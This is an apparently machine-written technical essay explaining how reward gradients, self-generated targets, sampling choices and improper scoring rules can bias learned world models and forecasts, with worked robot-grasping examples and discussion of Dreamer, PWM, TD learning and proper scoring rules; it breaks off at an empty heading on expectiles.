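# What makes a learning target grounded rather than self-serving

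## What is a learning target, and when is it grounded?

In machine learning, a *target* is the value a training procedure compares with a system's prediction. If a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, the target is whether rain fell. Training then adjusts the model to shrink the difference, and over many days the forecasts come to follow the weather. This works because the rain does not depend on the forecast. Some learning systems lack this independence and can improve their training score by changing what counts as the right answer, by changing the events the score depends on, or by being rewarded for predicting good outcomes. Their beliefs can then drift from the evidence while the score keeps improving.

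Designers have three common safeguards against this drift, each of which blocks something different: a well-chosen scoring rule, a target the system cannot influence, and a rule about which parts of the calculation may drive learning.

### A robot that forecasts its own success

A warehouse robot arm picks items from a bin. Before each item, it predicts the chance that a grasp will succeed, then either tries or skips. A successful grasp earns 1 point, every attempt loses half a point, and skipping earns nothing, so trying raises the expected score only if grasps succeed more than half the time. In this example, they actually succeed 40% of the time.

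The forecast, p, comes from a network with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, written θ. Those that determine what the robot predicts about the world are its *belief parameters*. The rule that turns a situation into an action (here, "try if p is above one half") is the *policy*. A *loss* measures how bad a prediction was. A common one is the squared error (p − y)², where the target y is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The *gradient* of the loss is how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. Suppose that during training the robot attempts every item, whatever it forecasts, and applies its policy only once it starts work. At a forecast of 0.7, the average slope of the loss with respect to the forecast is 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6. Because this slope is positive, training lowers the forecast, and the steps shrink to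 zero as it approaches 0.4.

A robot that starts work too early, with its forecast still at 0.7, tries every item and loses points on average. Its forecast implies that each attempt earns 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 points, but attempts on the actual bin average 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The first figure is an *imagined return*, the total reward computed by the system's own model. The second is a *realised return*, the reward the system actually receives.

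Larger agents have the same parts. A *world model* predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and the agent can rehearse plans inside it. A *value function* predicts the return from a given state onward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that most designers fit the world model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable. They then train the policy for return inside that model, and the policy can exploit any errors in the model.

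### Three places where a parameter can enter

In the simple version of the robot, θ affects only the forecast. In general it can enter the loss in three places:

L(θ) = average of ℓ( f_θ(z), T_θ(z) ), over cases z drawn from D_θ

Here f is the prediction, T is the target, D is the distribution of the data, and ℓ is the loss on a single case. To see what each place contributes, give each its own copy of the parameters, so that L(a, b, c) uses a in the prediction, b in the target and c in the distribution. Setting all three equal to θ recovers the original loss, and the chain rule gives

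dL/dθ = ∂L/∂a + ∂L/∂b + ∂L/∂c

For squared error the pieces are:

- the prediction term, the average of 2(f − T) ∇f
- the target term, the average of −2(f − T) ∇T
- the data term, the average of (f − T)² ∇log P_θ(z), where P_θ(z) is the probability of meeting case z

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) derived a version with two terms, one through the loss and one through the data, in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. Applying the same rule again separates the prediction from the target inside the loss.

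The prediction term produced the entire result in the example above. It moves the prediction toward the target, which is the same as moving it toward the evidence only if the target is evidence.

The target term moves the target toward the prediction. Suppose the robot's success label is T = 0.5y + 0.5p, where y is a weight sensor's reading and p is the robot's own forecast. If the forecast is 0.7 and the average label is 0.55, the prediction term is 2 × (0.7 − 0.55) = 0.3 and the target term is −0.15, which cancels half of the correction. If the label were just the forecast, the loss would be zero whatever happened in the bin, and the robot would learn nothing.

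Something close to that extreme happens in practice. BYOL and SimSiam train an image network to predict its own internal description of a second, altered view of the same picture. Both methods block the gradient through the target description. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* reports that removing this block leads to "representational collapse", in which the network gives every picture much the same description, which is easy to predict but useless.

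The data term changes which cases turn up, either through selection, as when a robot skips hard items and is never scored on them, or by influencing the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys cases of the second kind, including US school districts that forecast which students will graduate and help those with low forecasts, and navigation systems whose "fastest" route fills up because drivers take it.

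Ordinary training leaves the data term out, because recorded outcomes enter the computation as plain numbers and the software cannot differentiate through the behaviour of a crowd of drivers. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes the typical setting as one where the optimiser does not know how the data will respond to the model and has to estimate it. Izzo and colleagues built their algorithm to include the data term, because a bank that wants the lowest possible loss on its loan forecasts does better by anticipating how customers will react. But if the forecasts are meant to report the world, the term is a fault, because it pushes the model to lower its loss by changing the world.

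### Favourable bias and predictability bias

A *grounded update* changes belief parameters only in response to disagreement between a prediction and evidence that the prediction does not control. A *self-serving update* improves the training objective in some way other than making predictions more accurate. Self-serving updates produce two kinds of error that are easy to confuse.

*Favourable bias* is predicting more reward than the evidence supports. The plainest way to get it is to train belief parameters on an objective such as

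prediction loss − λ × imagined return

where λ sets the weight on predicted success. The added piece compares nothing with anything. It has a gradient of its own, and for the robot that gradient always raises the forecast. Designers sometimes do this on purpose: Wei and colleagues describe methods whose best-scoring world model overstates the chance of reaching high-value states.

*Predictability bias* is making the target or the world easier to predict, whether or not the result is desirable. Suppose the robot's objective is squared error alone, with no reward, and staff tidy the bin around items with high forecasts, so that a higher forecast p makes success more likely. Write q for the success rate and q′ for how fast it rises with the forecast. The data term is then (1 − 2p)q′. When the forecast is exactly right at p = q = 0.7, the prediction term is zero but the data term is −0.4q′, so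 a training step that included the data term would push the forecast up, toward near-certain success. At p = q = 0.3, the data term is +0.4q′ and the step would push the forecast down, toward near-certain failure, because that is also easier to predict.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study this incentive in a forecaster whose reports influence events. A forecaster that optimises both its report and the report's effect on the world may misstate its beliefs even when an accurate report exists.

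Deleting the λ term removes the direct incentive to overrate success but does not change the staff-and-bin problem. Blocking the gradient through the target keeps the label from drifting toward the forecast, but a λ term elsewhere in the objective can still change the belief parameters. A tester who checks only for over-optimism would miss a forecaster that is moving toward reliable failure.

### Stop-gradients and targets made of predictions

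A *stop-gradient* blocks a gradient by treating a quantity as a constant when computing how to change the parameters. The documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, defines it as the identity function with the flow of gradients cut off. For example, the slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, but with a stop-gradient around x the computed slope is 0, although x² is still 9 and still depends on x. Applied to a target, a stop-gradient removes the term that comes from differentiating the target from the update, although the target still depends on the parameters. This is one way to make learning run in a single direction, which the essay *Partial Agency* describes as changing the map to fit the territory.

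That gap matters most in *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, a standard way to train value functions. Suppose the robot's point arrives only when the item reaches a box, and set the cost of attempts aside. One could wait to see whether each item gets there and use the actual return as the target. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts this with the one-step TD target, which is available after a single move:

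r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, V is the learner's own value function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose the arm has just gripped an item, r is 0, γ is 0.9, and the network gives "holding an item" a value of 0.8. The target for the earlier state is then 0.72, all of which comes from the network. If the arm actually drops half of what it holds, the target should have been 0.45. Building the target for one prediction partly from another of the system's own predictions is called *bootstrapping*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) says the TD error was first described, in Sutton's 1988 paper, as the difference between successive predictions, and only later as target minus prediction.

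A *semi-gradient* update differentiates the loss through the prediction but not through the bootstrapped target, while a *full gradient* update differentiates through both. Mikulik and Hessel give a small example in *Advanced Automatic Differentiation in JAX*. A state's value is the dot product of its three features and the parameters (0.1, −0.1, 0). The first state, (1, 2, −1), has value −0.1, and the next, (2, 1, 0), has value 0.1. The reward is 1 and there is no discount, so the target is 1.1 and the error is 1.2. The full gradient is (2.4, −2.4, 2.4) and the semi-gradient is (−2.4, −4.8, 2.4), so the two updates move the first parameter in opposite directions.

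Carrying the example one step further, with a step size of 0.05, shows what each update does:

| | Prediction | Target | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | −0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| After a full-gradient step | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| After a semi-gradient step | 0.62 | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The full gradient closes more of the gap between prediction and target, partly by lowering the next state's estimated value, even though no new evidence about that state had arrived. The semi-gradient moves the prediction much further toward the old target, but the target also moves, from 1.10 to 1.58, because both states share parameters. *Dual RL* (2023) notes more generally that a semi-gradient step still changes the bootstrapped target used at the next iteration. Mikulik and Hessel add that the TD update "is not the gradient of any loss function", so it can't be treated as gradient descent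 on a fixed loss. Convergence needs its own proof, and *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) supplies one for two-layer networks in an idealised limit, with added noise and regularisation.

A TD target, r + γV(s′), is partly grounded, because the reward and the observed next state come from the world but V comes from the learner. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses "grounded" for signals that come from the world independently of the agent's model and beliefs. It also describes signals that are mixtures. When a person thinks of eating a salty cracker, the prediction that it will bring salt is learned, and the current need for salt comes from the body.

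### The three conditions

The three safeguards can now be stated exactly.

1. Proper scoring on observed data. Belief parameters change only to improve a strictly proper scoring rule, computed on outcomes that occurred. As Treutlein and Hudson define it, a rule is *proper* if, for an event with probability q, no report has a better expected score than q itself, and *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. Squared error qualifies. Absolute error does not: with a true success rate of 40%, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is 0.
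2. An independent target. For every attempt in the data, the target would have been the same number had the parameters been different. The weight sensor alone meets this condition. A label with the forecast mixed in fails it, with or without a stop-gradient, and so does an outcome that staff altered in response to the forecast. The condition does not restrict which attempts enter the data.
3. Semi-gradient updates with a target network. In TD learning, the update follows the loss through V(s) only, and an older or slowly updated copy of the network, called a *target network*, supplies the V(s′) in the target.

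A condition is *needed* if every system that avoids self-serving updates satisfies it, so one grounded system that breaks the condition shows that it is not needed. A condition is *enough* if every system that satisfies it avoids self-serving updates, so one system that satisfies it and still makes self-serving updates shows that it is not enough. Both questions need separate answers for favourable bias and predictability bias.

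Both questions are separate from accuracy. A rule about gradients limits what may change a belief, but a belief can be badly wrong even when nothing improper has changed it. Suppose the robot keeps learning at work, and its first few grasps of glass jars fail by bad luck. Its forecast for jars falls to 0.3, so it skips jars from then on and never gets the evidence that would correct the forecast. The forecast stays wrong even though every update was grounded. An ungrounded update can also make a forecast more accurate, as when a reward bonus raises one that was too low and happens to leave it about right.

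Even a very accurate world model can leave imagined and realised return far apart. Wei and colleagues restate a theorem that bounds the gap. When the policy is the one that gathered the data, the bound is

√2 · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × √ε

where R_max is the largest possible reward and ε limits the model's average error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Take rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.0001. With γ = 0.9 the permitted gap is about 1.3, against a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99 it is about 140, against a maximum return of 100, so for an agent that plans that far ahead the theorem guarantees nothing.

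## How can reward gradients bias a learned model?

A bonus for predicted success raises a forecast more when the bonus has a larger weight, and less when more evidence supports a lower forecast.

### Thirty successes in a hundred trials

The robot arm has tried to pick up metal tins 100 times and succeeded 30 times. Its forecast for tins is a single number, p. Under maximum likelihood, training raises the average log-likelihood of this record,

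0.3 ln p + 0.7 ln(1 − p)

which peaks at p = 0.3. Now add a × p, a bonus for predicting success. At the new peak the slope is zero:

0.3/p − 0.7/(1 − p) + a = 0

Multiplying by p(1 − p) turns this into a quadratic:

a p² + (1 − a) p − 0.3 = 0

An attempt still costs half a point and a success still earns 1. If 30% is also the true success rate, the solutions look like this:

| Weight a | Forecast p | Imagined points per attempt | Realised points per attempt |
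|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 0.01 | 0.302 | −0.198 | −0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.322 | −0.178 | −0.200 |
| 1 | 0.548 | +0.048 | −0.200 |

The forecast reaches one half when the weight a is 0.8. Above that weight, the robot tries every tin and loses a fifth of a point each time, although its model predicts a gain.

For small weights, the bias is about a p(1 − p), or 0.21a here, so forecasts near 50% move the most. The log-likelihood has curvature of magnitude 1/(p(1 − p)) at its peak, and adding a constant a to its gradient moves the peak by about a divided by that curvature. The approximation is nearly exact for the two small weights, giving 0.0021 for a = 0.01 and 0.021 for a = 0.1. For a = 1 it gives 0.21, while the true shift is 0.248.

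With no trials, the likelihood term vanishes and only a × p remains, so the objective is highest at p = 1, however small a is. Actions with few trials come close to this case. In a large dataset, the likelihood term averages over every record, so if tins make up 1% of the records, a weight of 0.01 acts on their forecast like a weight of 1 and raises it to 0.548. Forecasts for actions with many trials barely move.

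If the objective averages the log-likelihoods, more data does not remove the bias. With 3,000 successes in 10,000 trials, a = 1 still gives an estimate of 0.548, although the observed rate is 0.3. If the objective sums the log-likelihoods and the bonus keeps a fixed size, the bonus's effective weight is a divided by the number of trials, so the bias shrinks as trials accumulate. Reward-biased estimation, *Optimistic World Models* and *Mismatched No More* deliberately build a pull toward reward into model learning, but a system can also acquire one by accident.

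### One optimiser for the model and the policy

Reward gradients can bias a learned model most directly when one objective trains both the policy and the model. "Differentiable planning", one of the designs that Wei and colleagues survey, allows this by putting policy optimisation inside a differentiable program.

Let w be the share of tins the robot attempts, and let one optimiser adjust w and p together to maximise

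average log-likelihood + a × w × (p − 0.5)

The last factor is the imagined return, which pulls on the forecast p with strength a × w. If the robot skips every tin, w is 0 and there is no pull, so p settles at 0.3 and the robot keeps skipping. If the robot starts by attempting every tin and its forecast adjusts faster than its policy, then with a = 1 the forecast rises to 0.548. Attempts now appear profitable, so the optimiser keeps w at 1.

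At this weight, the optimistic solution is worse than the accurate forecast even by the system's own objective, scoring −0.69 against −0.61. Gradient training stays at the optimistic solution because every small step away lowers the score. At a = 2, the optimistic solution has a forecast of 0.711 and scores −0.55, and a perfect optimiser would choose it.

### Differentiating through imagined rollouts

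An agent can also improve its policy by asking how the imagined return changes with each action. Say the robot chooses a grip force u, and its model predicts a payoff of θu − u²/2, where θ measures how much gripping helps and the squared term is the cost of squeezing. The true value of θ is 0.6. The predicted payoff has two derivatives:

- with respect to the force, θ − u, which leads the robot to u = θ
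- with respect to the model's parameter, u, which is positive whenever the robot grips at all

One backward pass through the program can supply both. The derivative for the force improves the action, while the derivative for θ only makes the action look better. If the optimiser applies both, evidence has to hold θ back. Give the evidence the form of a penalty, (k/2)(θ − 0.6)², and the results are:

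| Training | θ | Force u | Imagined payoff | Realised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model frozen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Model free, k = 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Model free, k = 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

When k is 1 or less, θ and u grow without limit. The imagined payoff rises while the realised payoff falls, because the robot squeezes harder than is best for the real tin.

*Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the Dreamer family of agents, uses this kind of gradient while holding the model's parameters fixed. The value estimates depend on imagined states, which depend on imagined actions, so the gradient has to pass through the learned dynamics to reach the actor, the network that chooses actions. The model's outputs must therefore stay differentiable, because a stop-gradient on them would block the gradient the actor needs to learn.

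### A shared encoder

The leak is easier to miss when the model and the policy share a component. An *encoder* compresses an image into a short list of numbers that other networks use as input. In an *actor–critic* system, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts the return from each action in each state, a quantity written Q. If both networks use the same encoder, changing it to improve the actor also changes the critic's predictions.

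In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns Q without learning a model of the dynamics. They used six simulated control tasks and ten random seeds. SAC did far worse from images than from direct measurements of the simulated body. On a walking task, its average return was 33 from images and 974 from measurements.

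Yarats and colleagues trained the encoder to reconstruct the images. Updating it more often improved results, though they still fell short of those from agents with direct measurements. When the researchers also let the actor's and critic's gradients into the encoder, training became unstable and returns fell below those from reconstruction alone. They identified two causes, noise in the encoder's output and the actor's gradient. Blocking only the actor's gradient "improves results considerably", and their final method, SAC+AE, blocks it while letting the reconstruction and critic gradients through.

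Their explanation is that the actor's loss contains Q, and Q depends on the encoder, so every actor update also changes the function the actor is trained to maximise. The usual code for SAC makes this worse. In theory, the actor's loss compares its action probabilities with a normalised version of Q, so raising Q equally for all actions doesn't change the loss. Programmers drop the normalising term because it doesn't depend on the actor's own parameters, but it does depend on the encoder. Without that term, once the actor's gradient reaches the encoder, updates can lower the loss by raising Q for every action.

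The critic's gradient also carries reward information, but it comes from prediction error, so when a value estimate is above its target, the gradient adjusts the encoder to lower the estimate. Yarats and colleagues measured returns in the simulator but did not report how much Q overestimated them. Their result is good evidence that the actor's gradient damages a shared encoder, but only indirect evidence that the damage is an optimistic bias.

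### Separate training in Dreamer and PWM

All the published Dreamer agents keep the actor's objective away from the model, though the details have changed. In DreamerV2, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) explains, the model stays fixed during behaviour learning, so the actor and value gradients "do not affect its representations". Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which repeats the following cycle while it collects new experience:

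1. Draw recorded sequences from a replay buffer and train the world model to predict their images, rewards and endings.
2. Start from states in those sequences and let the model and the actor generate imagined trajectories up to 16 steps ahead.
3. Train the critic to predict the returns on those trajectories, and train the actor to choose actions with higher returns.

DreamerV3's actor loss puts a stop-gradient around the imagined return and differentiates only the log-probability of the chosen action. This estimator, called Reinforce, does not differentiate the return with respect to the dynamics, so reward gradients cannot reach the model by that route. *Dream-MPC* (2026) gives pseudocode for a Dreamer-based agent in which the model, actor and critic also each have their own loss and update.

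The critic is less well protected, because its targets come from the model's predicted rewards. DreamerV3 also trains it on replayed trajectories, at 0.3 times the weight, which ties it to rewards from the environment. Hafner and colleagues found another source of falsely high predictions, which reward gradients did not cause. At the start of training, a randomly initialised reward predictor and critic could predict large rewards and delay learning. Starting their output weights at zero fixed most of this problem.

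A model trained without reward gradients can still be biased toward what is easy to predict. One of DreamerV3's losses moves the predicted representation toward the encoded image. Another, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoded image toward the prediction, making the encoding easier to predict. To stop the encoder from discarding too much information, DreamerV3 switches both losses off when the mismatch falls below a fixed threshold.

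Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4, the newest version listed on Hafner's website, on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play with no access to the game. They first train a large transformer to predict video from actions. Next they add small output networks, called heads, for the policy and the reward, while continuing to train on the video loss. In the last phase, reinforcement learning in imagination updates only the policy head and a value head, and the transformer stays frozen. The task instruction also cannot directly affect the video predictions, because the part of the network that receives it takes input from the rest but sends none back.

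Hafner and colleagues add that training the whole transformer in the last phase brings small further gains but takes more compute. In that case, the dynamics and reward losses must stay on "to preserve their functions". In the tins example, these losses correspond to the evidence that keeps a forecast from drifting.

Dreamer 4 also guards against optimism from the data. Half of its training sequences are sampled uniformly, and the other half show a player completing one of the tasks. The dynamics loss uses only the uniform half "to avoid optimistic generations". A model of the tins trained on such a mixture would learn a success rate of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, even with a perfect scoring rule and no reward term.

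*Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 variant that does not take this precaution. It draws a quarter of each world-model batch from stretches of experience containing a success. In the tins example, sampling this way would raise the learned probability from 0.3 to 0.475. The distortion arises only where the outcome is random given what the model can see. If the image and the action determine what happens next, extra successes give the model more training on those cases without changing the correct prediction.

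In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. It also beat a version that had copied human play but had not trained in imagination, so practice inside a frozen model improved results in the real game. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses a similar order for the Atari game Boxing, first fitting the task heads to the world model's frozen features and then training the policy on imagined play.

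In *PWM*, Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2025) separate model learning from policy learning on principle. They treat the encoder, dynamics and reward predictor as supervised problems with fixed targets, and the policy and critic as problems with moving targets. PWM trains one world model on data from many tasks, then extracts a policy for each task in under ten minutes by differentiating through the model. Georgiev and colleagues credit "this decoupling of the supervised and RL objectives" with more stable and efficient learning, and report rewards up to 27% higher than TD-MPC2, an earlier method, on a set of 80 tasks. The two methods also differ in how they train the policy and whether they plan while acting, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of decoupling. Only the reward targets are strictly fixed, because the target for the next state is the encoder's own output behind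 a stop-gradient, which changes as the encoder learns.

PWM also shows that a less accurate model can produce a better policy, which is an argument against making accuracy the only goal. In a toy problem, a ball flies toward a wall and sticks if it hits, so a small change in the launch angle can change the distance abruptly. Gradient descent on the true dynamics ended 16.85 short of the best score. With a learned model whose error was 0.71, it ended 16.05 short, and with a smoother model whose error was 1.13, it ended 3.47 short. The smoothing came from the network's design, which the designers fixed in advance, and training did not reward the model for predicting a longer throw.

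### Planning by assuming success

Optimism about the world can also arise without a gradient. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains a way of planning that treats success as already observed. Each time step gets a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal, with the probability of "yes" proportional to exp(reward). The planner assumes "yes" at every step and infers which actions probably led there. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to its probability under the dynamics times exp(total reward).

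This works well when every action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, assuming success changes the odds of the outcomes along with the odds of the actions. Take a lottery that wins with probability 0.01, with a reward of 5 for a win and 0 for a loss. Since exp(5) is about 148.4, the inferred chance of winning is

(0.01 × 148.4) / (0.01 × 148.4 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.60

Bayes' rule correctly gives 0.60 as the chance that the ticket won, given success. The mistake is using 0.60 as the chance that a ticket will win. The planner's value for holding a ticket is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), which is 0.91, while the true expected reward is 0.05. At a price of 0.5, buying appears to gain 0.41 but loses 0.45 on average. Doubling the prize to 10 raises the inferred chance to 0.996, although the actual chance of winning has not changed.

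Levine traces the problem to the assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics but is penalised for departing from the true ones. For the lottery, 0.60 is the probability that maximises expected reward minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real odds. The tins involve a similar trade-off, and for a small reward r the shift is about r p(1 − p) in both cases.

Levine fixes this by holding the dynamics and starting conditions at their true form and letting inference change only the policy. The value of an action is then its reward plus the *expected* value of the next state, instead of the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and the ticket is worth 0.05 again. He shows that this is still a legitimate form of approximate inference, which searches for the best-matching behaviour among those that don't change the dynamics. A system with a learned model can hold only that model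 fixed, not the true dynamics, so any errors already in the model remain.

Optimistic trajectories do less harm if the planner corrects for their optimism. Wei and colleagues describe a method by Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) that multiplies the return of each generated trajectory by the trajectory's true probability divided by its probability under the model. If the model generated only winning tickets, each would get a weight of 0.01, and the estimate would be 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, which is correct. In practice, a classifier has to estimate the weights by distinguishing real transitions from generated ones, so the accuracy of the correction depends on the classifier.

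### Comparing imagined and realised return

The simulation theorem that Wei and colleagues restate takes the reward function as known. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, allow for a learned reward model. For deterministic dynamics, and models that respond smoothly enough to small changes, they bound the gap between imagined and realised return by

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn

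where ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in reward and dynamics, and C grows with how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy react to small changes. In 525 test configurations the bound always held, and the median gap was only 1.5% of it.

A constant reward bias, however, can produce the largest return error allowed by the bound. If the robot with the 0.548 forecast attempts one tin per step, with γ = 0.9 and the average payoff as the reward, its imagined return is +0.48 and its realised return is −2.00. The gap of 2.48 is the reward error, 0.248, divided by 1 − γ, or 0.1.

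Timor and colleagues prove that random reward errors with an average of zero leave the policy gradient correct on average, and that the extra noise shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. But averaging does not remove a systematic bias in the gradient, so running more imagined trials cannot expose it. A million imagined tins would still show a gain of 0.048 per attempt, even though a few dozen real ones would be enough to refute it.

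Smaller leaks are much harder to detect this way. Detecting the bias at two standard errors takes about 14 real attempts at a = 1, about 1,800 at a = 0.1, and about 190,000 at a = 0.01. A gap between the two returns also doesn't identify its cause, since a policy can exploit errors in a model that was trained without any reward gradient. A cleaner check is to train two copies of the model on the same data, one with the reward gradient blocked, and compare their forecasts for the same actions. Both copies share the noise in the data, so the comparison shows the gradient's effect directly.

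Letting reward influence a predictor does not by itself reward good news. In task-based learning, which Donti, Amos and Kolter proposed in 2017, the quality of a decision trains the forecast behind it, but the score comes from what really happened. To see the difference, let the robot attempt a share w(p) of the tins that rises with its forecast. The slopes with respect to the forecast are:

- imagined return: w′(p) × (p − 0.5) + w(p)
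- realised return: w′(p) × (0.3 − 0.5)

The imagined version has an extra term, w(p), which rewards predicting success and is positive whenever the robot attempts anything. The realised version lacks this term and has a negative slope, so training lowers the forecast and the robot attempts fewer tins.

The slope is still negative at p = 0.3, so training on decision quality alone pushes the forecast below the true value. For an item with a 70% success rate, it pushes the forecast above 0.7, because a more extreme forecast gives a more decisive policy. The resulting forecasts support good choices but aren't reliable as probabilities.

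*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) introduces Agima, a single model that proposes actions and generates pictures of their consequences. Supervised training teaches it both skills, and reinforcement learning then improves its planning with "only task-level rewards". An overly optimistic picture gets no reward unless it leads to a better action. But if those rewards also update the parameters that generate the pictures, a false picture that leads to the right action gets as much reward as a true one.

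## Does a proper scoring rule on observed data prevent favourable bias?

If the objective has no reward term, a robot's forecast depends only on the scoring rule and the data. Training with a strictly proper rule moves the forecast towards the true probability if the data reflect the world the robot will face. The forecast can still be biased favourably if the rule counts good surprises more heavily than bad ones, or if the data contain too many successes.

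### Why the best forecast is the true probability

Proper scoring rules began in weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A scoring rule S(p, y) gives a number to a forecast p once the outcome y, 1 or 0, arrives. Here higher is better. If the event has probability q, the average score is

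q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)

For a proper rule this average peaks at p = q, and for a strictly proper rule it peaks only there. Two strictly proper rules are in common use:

- the logarithmic score, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't
- the Brier score, −(p − y)², which is squared error with the sign reversed

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which became a journal article in 2007, showed that all proper rules have the same structure. Apart from a technical condition on infinite scores, a rule for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when some convex function G gives

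S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p) G′(p)

S(p, 0) = G(p) − p G′(p)

It is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward everywhere and has no straight stretches.

G(q) is the average score of a forecaster who reports the true probability q. Reporting p corresponds to the tangent to the curve G at p. The tangent's height at 0 is the score if the event doesn't happen, its height at 1 is the score if it does, and its height at q is the average score. Since G is convex, it never drops below its tangents, so no report can average more than G(q), and reporting q achieves that average. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). At q = 0.3 the curve's height is −0.21, while the tangent for a report of 0.8 has a height of −0.46, so a robot that reports 0.8 for its tins loses a quarter of a point per forecast on average.

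The slope of the average score shows what training does. For the logarithmic score the average is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is positive for any forecast between 0 and 1, so the slope is positive when the forecast is too low, negative when it is too high, and zero only at p = q. The slope doesn't depend on the value of a success, so the forecast for tins moves in the same way whether a successful grasp earns 1 point or loses 50. In the tins example, the bonus for predicted success added a constant a to this slope, which caused all of the bias.

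Other smooth proper rules behave the same way. Differentiating the height of the tangent line gives (q − p) G″(p), which is the error multiplied by a weight that is never negative. The weight is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score. A designer can choose an asymmetric rule, such as those Gneiting and Raftery discuss, that penalises errors more at high probabilities than at low ones. This changes how fast the forecast moves, but it still stops at q.

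### What the guarantee assumes

Training uses recorded outcomes in place of the true probability, so the guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect those outcomes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules stated this assumption explicitly, and many real forecasts violate it.

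The record must also be representative, with successes and failures appearing in their true proportions for each kind of item and each action. It may not be representative if the agent's own choices leave gaps.

There must also be enough data, because small samples make forecasts wrong, though the scoring rule does not tilt the errors toward success. If the robot has tried three tins, the best-scoring forecast is its success rate on those three. With a true rate of 0.3, it will have failed all three times with probability 0.34 and succeeded all three times with probability 0.03, so a forecast of 0 is much more likely than a forecast of 1. The average forecast over all possible records is exactly 0.3.

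Finally, the model must be flexible enough to express the right answer. Wei and colleagues note that a limited model can still have some error even with infinite data. Suppose a network can only forecast p for jars and 2p for boxes, the true rates are 0.2 and 0.6, and the record contains equal numbers of both. Training with the Brier score then gives forecasts of 0.28 for jars and 0.56 for boxes, while the logarithmic score gives about 0.276 and 0.553. Under both rules, the forecast is too high for jars and too low for boxes because one must be double the other, and this would happen whichever item was worth more. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, as the small difference between these results illustrates.

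### Improper losses that are not optimistic

An improper rule produces wrong forecasts, but they need not be favourable ones. The *linear score* gives a forecaster the probability it assigned to whatever happened, which is p after a success and 1 − p after a failure. These are the average scores for tins with a success rate of 30%:

| Forecast | Logarithmic | Brier | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −0.30 | 0.70 |
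| 0.3 | −0.61 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | −1.19 | −0.46 | 0.38 |

The slope of the average linear score is 2q − 1, which doesn't depend on p, so training pushes the forecast to 0 for tins and to 1 for an item with a 70% success rate. The forecast moves toward the more likely outcome, whether or not it is the better one. It would be too high for a bin of easy items and too low for a bin of hard ones.

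The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Gneiting and Raftery consider a quantity that follows a standard bell curve and a forecaster who reports a narrow flat distribution around zero. If that distribution runs from −0.5 to 0.5, its average linear score is 0.38, while the true distribution scores only 0.28. A world model trained to maximise the linear score would become overconfident.

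A scoring rule does not have to be *strictly* proper to prevent favourable bias in predicted rewards. Expected squared error on a numerical return is lowest when the prediction equals the average return, so it does not penalise a forecaster who gets the average right but the rest of the distribution wrong. Squared error is therefore enough to rule out favourable bias if an agent cares only about average return.

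### Expectiles

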